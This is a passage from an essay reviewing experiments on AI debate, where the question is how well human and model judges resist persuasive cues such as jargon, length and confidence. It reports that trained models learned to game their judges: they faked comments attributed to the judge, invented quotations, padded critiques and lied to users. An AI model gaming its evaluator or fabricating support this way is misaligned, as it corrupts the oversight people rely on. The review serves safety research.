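Judges may instead have called an argument biased because they had already rejected it. Their answers also show little sign that they detected the actual bias. In the altered debates, 55% of judges reported noticing a bias, compared with 49% in the plain ones. Of the 164 who reported a bias in an altered debate, 88 (54%) named the right side, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

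### An opponent who couldn't answer

The experiment is weaker evidence about opponents than it first appears. Liu and colleagues created each altered debate by rewriting one side's arguments and leaving the other side's turns unchanged from the plain version. The opponent was therefore replying to the original speech, which the judge never saw, and could not respond to the altered one by naming the fallacy, translating the jargon or adding padding of its own. The 8.6 points measure what a cue gains when the opponent does not respond to it. A better test would let the opponent read the altered speech first, and tell it to rebut the cue in some debates and copy it in others.

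The figure is probably too high as an estimate of what jargon or fallacies do in general, because it comes only from altered debates that swayed AI judges. This selection matters less for predicting the effects of training, which also favours arguments that move its judge, though here a model was instructed to use the cues. The confidence interval is probably also a little too narrow, because it treats the human judges as independent even though about five of them read each altered debate.

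### Do people judge better with two sides?

Other researchers have asked whether debate helps people find the truth at all. They usually compare it with consultancy, where a lone arguer defends the correct answer half the time. Judges in both conditions know that an arguer may be defending a falsehood.

| Debates | Right after debate | Right after consultancy | Right without any argument |
|---|---|---|---|
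| Michael, human debaters | 84% | 74% | About 50% |
| Michael, GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | About 50% |
| Khan, GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Rahman, GPT-4o | 70% | 60% | 61–63% |
| Carro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% | 41% before debate, 51% before consultancy |

Michael and colleagues had judges answer hard questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had the whole story and could show the judge short passages that the software marked as genuine. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn and consultants up to 1,500, so neither side could win by writing more. Judges reached better verdicts with human debaters than with human consultants (p = 0.04).

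The consultants quoted more of the story than the debaters did. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters needed less evidence because a claim becomes more believable when an informed opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. An opposing debater would have had every reason to present it.

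Adding an opponent did not make judges more accurate when GPT-4 was arguing, perhaps because its arguments for wrong answers were already unconvincing. When GPT-4 argued alone, as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time if it defended the right one. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, judges were deceived 40% of the time.

The researchers attributed about two of the mistaken verdicts in human debates to rhetoric and style. Far more often, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence (46%) or the judge had missed a clear argument (38%). This suggests that style did little harm in these debates, but the researchers could count only the cases where its influence was visible, and judges may not know what swayed them.

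### More persuasive debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also used stories that the judges couldn't read, with models as debaters. In the final test, 21 trained people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Debate's advantage over consultancy was about the same as with Michael's human debaters, and this time the advantage with AI debaters was statistically significant.

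They also tested the effect of making arguers more persuasive. A model drafted up to 32 versions of an argument, and a second model, which couldn't see the story, kept the one it rated most likely to win. Among 20 debaters built from four language models, those that won more often also led judges to more accurate verdicts. With consultants, who had no opponent, the same kind of selection for approval made judges less accurate, because it helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones.

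Most of that evidence comes from AI judges. Khan and colleagues also tested human judges, who were likewise less accurate with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4 Turbo. The models had also learned to be honest in earlier training, and sometimes conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. Part of the truth's advantage may therefore come from the models' reluctance to lie. That can't explain all of it, since Michael's human debaters lied well and their judges were still right 84% of the time.

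Two rules of the experiment also favoured the truth. The researchers rejected arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150, because an AI judge had preferred debaters who wrote longer arguments. They also marked genuine quotations for the judge. AI judges were less accurate than usual when they saw the arguments without the quotations, and more accurate than usual when they saw only the quotations. The debaters' own prose evidently helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater could make up a story in which its answer is correct.

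### Judges who already have a view

Real judges often hold an opinion before a debate starts, a problem the story experiments avoid. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Both kinds of session lasted three rounds, and the models could cite reference material.

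Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both judges with mainstream views and sceptics. Consultants lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy from 63% to 56% but raised the sceptics' from 59% to 64%. Debate's lead over consultancy was much larger among mainstream judges (15 points, against 5 for the sceptics) because consultancy made them less accurate.

An opponent was most useful for protecting judges who were already right. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned it about half the time. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of all consultancies, compared with 9% of debates.

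In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested debate on less familiar subjects, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, with 507 people across five experiments. They chose judges so that about half started with a false belief about the subject. Debaters had three turns of up to 100 words, and neither debater had a hidden text to quote from. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028), while consultancy made no significant difference.

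The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the debate group happened to start well below half. With 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy, the final 9-point gap between them could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.25). But when Carro and colleagues included people who read a debate before discussing it in a group, 61% were right, which is better than guessing.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found no overall benefit in a situation closer to everyday use. In the study, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time. Half read the model's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. This made them more accurate where the model was wrong, but the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. Hearing both sides helps most when the arguer is often wrong, as a consultant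 is by design.

### Training against a critic

None of these experiments with human judges trained the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. One model solved a problem and a copy of it criticised the solution. The judge voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

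Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. It adopted an authoritative tone and wrote comments falsely attributed to the judge or the critic. Those comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them later. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these habits, and accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that. Accuracy reached 77.3% in training with an automatic check of the answers.

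This is direct evidence that an opponent can stop a model from learning a cue, but the opponent had to criticize the solver's solution. When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two rival solutions without any criticism, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw only one. Critics that didn't learn along with the solver were no better than no critic.

The critic then exploited the judge's bias towards length. In early trials with no word limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won on almost every problem. The solver had already finished writing, so it could not rebut the criticism or match its length. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

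In another experiment, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution and write in bold and capitals when the judge was weakened. After the researchers gave the solver a turn to rebut the critic, the judge went back to examining the mathematics, and both its verdicts and the solver's accuracy improved. But the solver also copied the critic's use of bold and capitals.

The judge in all these results was a model, and mathematics has clear right answers. Human judges may respond differently to both debaters and critics, and even AI judges differ from one another. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant.

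### When does the truth outweigh the cue?

Liu's and Khan's results are compatible because a cue can help whichever side uses it, even though being right helps more. The Bradley–Terry formula adds the two advantages. The table shows how the accuracy judges reached in each set of debates would change if only the false side gained a cue with a bonus of 0.35.

| Debates | Right with no added cue | Right if only the false side has the cue |
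|---|---|---|
| Khan | 88% | 84% |
| Michael, human debaters | 84% | 79% |
| Rahman | 70% | 62% |
| Carro | 58% | 49% |
| Liu | 51% | 43% |

The same cue lowers judges' accuracy by 4 points in Khan's debates and by about twice as much when the sides are more evenly matched. The drop in Khan's debates may be even smaller, since judges who can see a decisive quotation need other signs less. But even there, a debater wins more often with the cue than without it. A model can therefore still learn the cue when the truth has a large advantage, even though that advantage limits the effect on verdicts.

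Evidence that the judge can check seems to matter most for the size of that advantage. Khan's and Michael's judges had verified quotations, while Carro's had only the debaters' word. According to Carro and colleagues, earlier experiments also found no consistent benefit from debate when the debaters had no source text hidden from the judge. In one of the detective stories, for example, a necklace has vanished from a bedroom, and dents in the carpet implicate a guest in pointed heels. The other side accused a colonel whose baggy suit had large pockets. Of the 34 judges who explained their choice by physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. That comparison is partly circular, since anyone who mentions the dents is likely to accuse the guest, but it does show that the decisive clue was in the debate and that some judges overlooked it.

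The honest debater also has to find the flaw in its opponent's argument. In two thirds of the mistaken verdicts in Khan's debates, the correct debater had chosen its quotations badly, an error a better debater could avoid. Obfuscated arguments are harder to answer because even a skilled opponent can't locate the flaw.

Developers could also ask several people to judge each debate. Carro and colleagues combined judges' verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, and accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Voting removes errors that differ from judge to judge, but not a preference that the judges share. If each judge is right 79% of the time, as in the table's second row, a majority of seven independent judges would be right 96% of the time. If a cue has lowered each judge's accuracy to 43%, the majority would be right only 35% of the time.

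## Do expert, motivated or forewarned judges resist?

Adding more judges doesn't help when the same cue sways most of them, so a developer might want better judges instead. It can hire specialists, pay judges for correct verdicts, warn them about persuasion or give them a checklist. Alternatively, it can correct the scores afterwards.

### Professional judges

Trial judges have more practice than almost anyone at hearing two sides. In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) gave 252 Florida trial judges three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but 69% of the judges said ten. The judges averaged 1.23 right answers out of three, slightly more than students at the University of Michigan and slightly fewer than students at Harvard. Judges with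 more years on the bench did no better.

The judges who wrongly answered ten cents also thought the puzzle was easy. On average, they guessed that 91% of their colleagues would get it right, while the judges who answered correctly guessed 65%. More judges solved the second puzzle (44%) than the first (28%), although it takes more arithmetic, probably because it looks harder and people are therefore less likely to trust their first thought. Judges don't have that cue to doubt their first thought when they read a fluent, confident argument.

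Judges made similar mistakes on legal questions. In one experiment, Guthrie and colleagues asked judges how much they would award a schoolteacher who had lost his right arm in a road accident. Those who learned that his lawyer had demanded $10 million awarded $2.21 million on average, compared with $808,000 among those who heard only that he wanted a significant payment. A few very large awards account for much of that gap, since the median rose only from $700,000 to $1 million. In another experiment, the defendant argued that the claim fell below the court's $75,000 minimum. Nearly all the judges rejected the argument, but their average award was about 30% lower than that of judges who never saw it.

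Judges were told how likely a barrel was to fall if workers had secured it badly, then asked how likely it was that a barrel that fell had been badly secured. About 40% chose the right range, compared with fewer than 20% of doctors given a nearly identical medical problem. Professional experience may therefore help a little, but it doesn't make people immune to such errors.

### People who know the subject

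Knowing the subject seems to help judges resist more than knowing how to judge does. The neuroscience experts weren't impressed by irrelevant brain scans, and the mathematicians and scientists weren't impressed by a meaningless equation. Both groups could see that the added material explained nothing.

Expertise may not protect people far beyond their own specialty. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts rated research answers and then reconsidered cases where a model's verdict differed from theirs. After reading the model's reasons, they could keep their own verdict, switch to the model's, or accept the model's as another reasonable view. They kept their own only 15 to 17% of the time, whether or not the topic was in their deepest specialty. They switched significantly more often when it was outside that specialty, and tended to accept the model's verdict as another reasonable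 view when it was inside. There was no independent answer to check the verdicts against, so some experts may have been right to switch.

Experts and crowdworkers can also disagree about what a good answer is. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examined replies that experts considered dismissive. In 48% of those conversations, at least one crowdworker credited the reply with validating the person's emotions or showing understanding. One careless rater is enough for a conversation to count, but the result suggests that a model trained on crowdworkers' ratings could be rewarded for dismissive replies. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' labels shifted towards a model's suggestions, but did not establish whether specialists would resist better.

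Liu and colleagues asked judges in the detective debates about their experience of debating, judging debates and solving mysteries, and none of it reliably protected them from the cues. Judges very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those with little familiarity. The difference was barely statistically significant, and with so many comparisons it could easily be chance. Familiarity with the trick used in a debate made no difference to how often judges sided with the debater who used it (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.14).

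Even judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and each extra point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds of choosing the side with the cue. Carro and colleagues improved accuracy by giving more weight to confident judges' verdicts, but doing so here could have reduced accuracy.

Developers also can't rely on specialists for everything, because specialists are expensive and a model may eventually know more than any available specialist, which is the situation debate was designed for.

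### Pay and time

Liu and colleagues offered judges a bonus for accuracy and didn't let them vote until a minimum time had passed for each turn. The minimums totaled only 61 to 83 seconds per debate, enough to stop judges from skipping the text but not from skimming it. The cues still affected verdicts. Every judge had the same bonus and timer, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the effect would have been larger without them.

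The judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment also earned more for correct verdicts, yet they accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. Guthrie and colleagues cite a review in which financial incentives had mixed effects on judgment. The bat-and-ball puzzle suggests that this is because a bonus makes people willing to check an answer, but they see no need to if they think it's obvious.

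Giving judges more time has a similar problem. Guthrie and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on quick impressions under time pressure, so a very short limit probably does harm. That doesn't show that an extra ten minutes would help a judge who has no way to find the error. A tool for looking things up might help. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it was badly wrong. Verification tools made users more sceptical. This would improve judges' decisions only if they became more sceptical mainly of false answers.

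### Warning people that someone will try to persuade them

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, combined experiments in which researchers warned people that a persuasive message was coming. Before the message arrived, the warned people moved towards its position by d = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.46, from 20 studies). The shift was larger when the warning mentioned an intent to persuade (0.42) than when it gave only the topic and the position (0.22). But once the message had arrived, warnings made people resist it.

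The early shift matters when the arguer is rewarded for changing judges' beliefs. If a developer warns judges which side the arguer will take and then asks for their starting belief, the warning may already have moved that belief towards the arguer's side. The arguer would then get less credit than it earned. Asking for the starting belief before giving the warning avoids this.

Personal involvement seems to change the early shift. Three experiments compared issues with high and low stakes for the participants. Warnings moved people away from the coming message when the stakes were high (d between −0.23 and −0.35), and towards it or not at all when the stakes were low (0.02 to 0.35). None of the six estimates is statistically significant by itself, but all three experiments showed the same pattern. Someone paid to judge a stranger's question is closer to the low-stakes group.

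People can also resist persuasion without getting better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Wood and Quinn found no significant evidence that a warning's effect after the message depended on the strength of the arguments. If warned people resist good and bad arguments equally, the warning lowers every arguer's score and does little to favour the honest ones. It would not change a judge's choice between two arguers, because the judge would discount both equally. Debate judges are already forewarned, since they know that one side is defending a falsehood.

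### Telling people that an AI wrote it

Labeling a message as AI-generated is a milder kind of warning, and it seems to do very little for single messages. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) showed people policy messages with an AI label, a human label or no label. The messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Among those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the label had no significant effect on how far their views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

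Other results conflict. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. But people can rate an argument unpersuasive and still be moved by it. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were *more* willing to hear opposing views from an AI, partly because they thought an AI has no wish to persuade, which is false of a model trained to do so.

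People may be less guarded in conversation when they believe their partner is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise, with a language model that always argued against their view. Some thought they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less: they used fewer negations and fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They were also more persuaded.

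Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in trying with a machine, whose position they think is fixed. Arguing back makes people produce reasons for what they already believe, so those who don't bother are easier to persuade. Three variations support this. The AI's advantage shrank when Tomaino and Jung told participants that the AI could be persuaded, when they gave participants the goal of persuading it, and when participants received a message they couldn't answer. The last result fits the experiment with labelled policy messages, which also allowed no reply. Tomaino's account gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was.

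Another experiment with conversations found no such difference. According to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, 955 people described a conspiracy theory or another doubtful belief and then discussed it with GPT-4o for two rounds. Their belief fell by about as much whether they thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. This may be because people also argue less with an expert, or because two rounds left too little room for argument. FBK Magazine reports that people in online debates agreed with their opponent more often when they believed it was an AI, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the agreement or the belief came first. Some people may have changed their minds and then decided that such a convincing opponent must be an AI.

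Most judges of model answers know that a model wrote them, so Tomaino's result could apply whenever a judge talks with the arguer. Having judges write their best objection before they vote might help, but this is untested, and people who argue back also defend the mistaken beliefs they started with. The model can also argue back. MIT Sloan describes a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group in which a model defended its original answer harder the more they challenged it. The article recommends checking answers outside the chat and training staff to recognise persuasion tactics, but the study tested neither.

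### Checklists, reasons and rubrics

Guthrie and colleagues think professional judges err partly because they seldom learn how their decisions turned out. For example, a judge who releases a defendant before trial may never hear whether the defendant came back. People who rate chatbot answers also seldom learn how their judgments turned out. Guthrie and colleagues propose more time, written reasons, training, feedback from peers, and checklists. They support these proposals with research on other tasks but did not test them on judges' verdicts.

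The results of that research are mixed. Training in statistics has improved people's reasoning in several studies. Asking people for their reasons improved their estimates of the length of the Amazon, but made them worse at predicting which advertisements others would like. Asking judges for written reasons should therefore help most on factual questions, and could make their ratings of style or tone worse.

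Liu and colleagues say that checklists have increased agreement between judges. But agreement doesn't show that judges are accurate, because they could all be falling for the same cue. Liu and colleagues suggest having debate judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they vote, but say this needs testing.

Their data show how a plausible checklist item, such as "look for physical evidence", could help judges with one story but not another. Overall, judges who explained their verdict mainly by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But most of the difference comes from the story of the missing necklace. In the story of a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence were right 63% of the time, compared with 76% for the others.

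Cruz and Lombrozo had readers try to explain the material themselves, which roughly halved the advantage jargon gave an explanation. This is the best-tested change to what judges do. Judging each claim's truth on first reading also greatly reduced the effect of repetition. Both methods give readers a specific task, whereas a bonus or a warning only encourages them to take more care.

### Correcting the scores

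A developer can also let judges favour long answers and then subtract the advantage. The usual method adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma d)}}$$

Here, s is each assistant's rating, d is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ is the bonus for length. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates the ratings and the length bonus together. The adjusted ranking then uses only the ratings, as if every pair of answers had been equally long. Style adjustment adds similar terms for countable features such as list items and bold text.

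Suppose an assistant wins 65% of its votes against a rival, and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer. Adjusting for length with the bonus of 0.39 from the second round of votes in Huang and colleagues' study lowers its win rate to 56%, which removes 9 of its 15 points above an even split.

Some of those points may have been deserved. Voters may have chosen longer answers because they contained a useful step or a needed warning, and the formula counts those votes as a preference for length. If half the bonus came from useful content, the fair win rate would be 60%. The useful share could be more than half, since people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests usually rejected answers that were longer only because of padding.

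Comparing a padded answer with the original isolates the effect of length much better than a correction based on ordinary votes, but someone has to write the pairs. Training can also overcorrect, as it apparently did in several of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested.

There is decent evidence that adjusting a judge's scores for cues such as length improves rankings. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* found that correcting a model judge's scores for length brings its ranking of chatbots closer to the human one. But human votes also favour length somewhat, so this shows that the model judge had overvalued length without showing that the corrected ranking is right. Adjusting the ranking also has no effect on models trained on the raw votes. And the method requires software to count the cue, which is easy for bullet points but hard for a misleading choice of quotations.

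### Does blocking one cue bring out another?

In the simplest case, two cues add separate bonuses and the base model uses them independently. The formula for ideal training then predicts that removing one bonus leaves the other cue exactly as common as before. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, however, penalizing length made the model more confident and less accurate.

One likely reason is that the two cues weren't independent. Hedges add words, so a penalty on length rewards a model for dropping them. The hedges would then disappear even if the reward model didn't score confident answers higher.

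Limited training pressure is another possible reason. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers, and length accounts for half the variance in their scores, a confident tone with the bonus of 0.35 used earlier would rise from 10% of answers to about 14%. If the developer removes length from the score, it would rise to about 17% instead, because tone would then account for a larger share of the variance.

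Williams and colleagues' booking model switched from lying to discouraging users once they filtered out the lies, a change that looked more deliberate. The penalties in the Old Bailey trials also curbed some dishonest tactics more than others.

These experiments used reward models or simulated users, so they don't show what would happen if human judges learned to ignore a cue. A model trained on those judges' verdicts would still be rewarded for using any cues they missed. A developer who trains judges to ignore jargon should therefore measure confidence, length and accuracy before and after, as Lamparth and colleagues did. If the developer measured only jargon, a drop would look like success even if the model had shifted to other cues.
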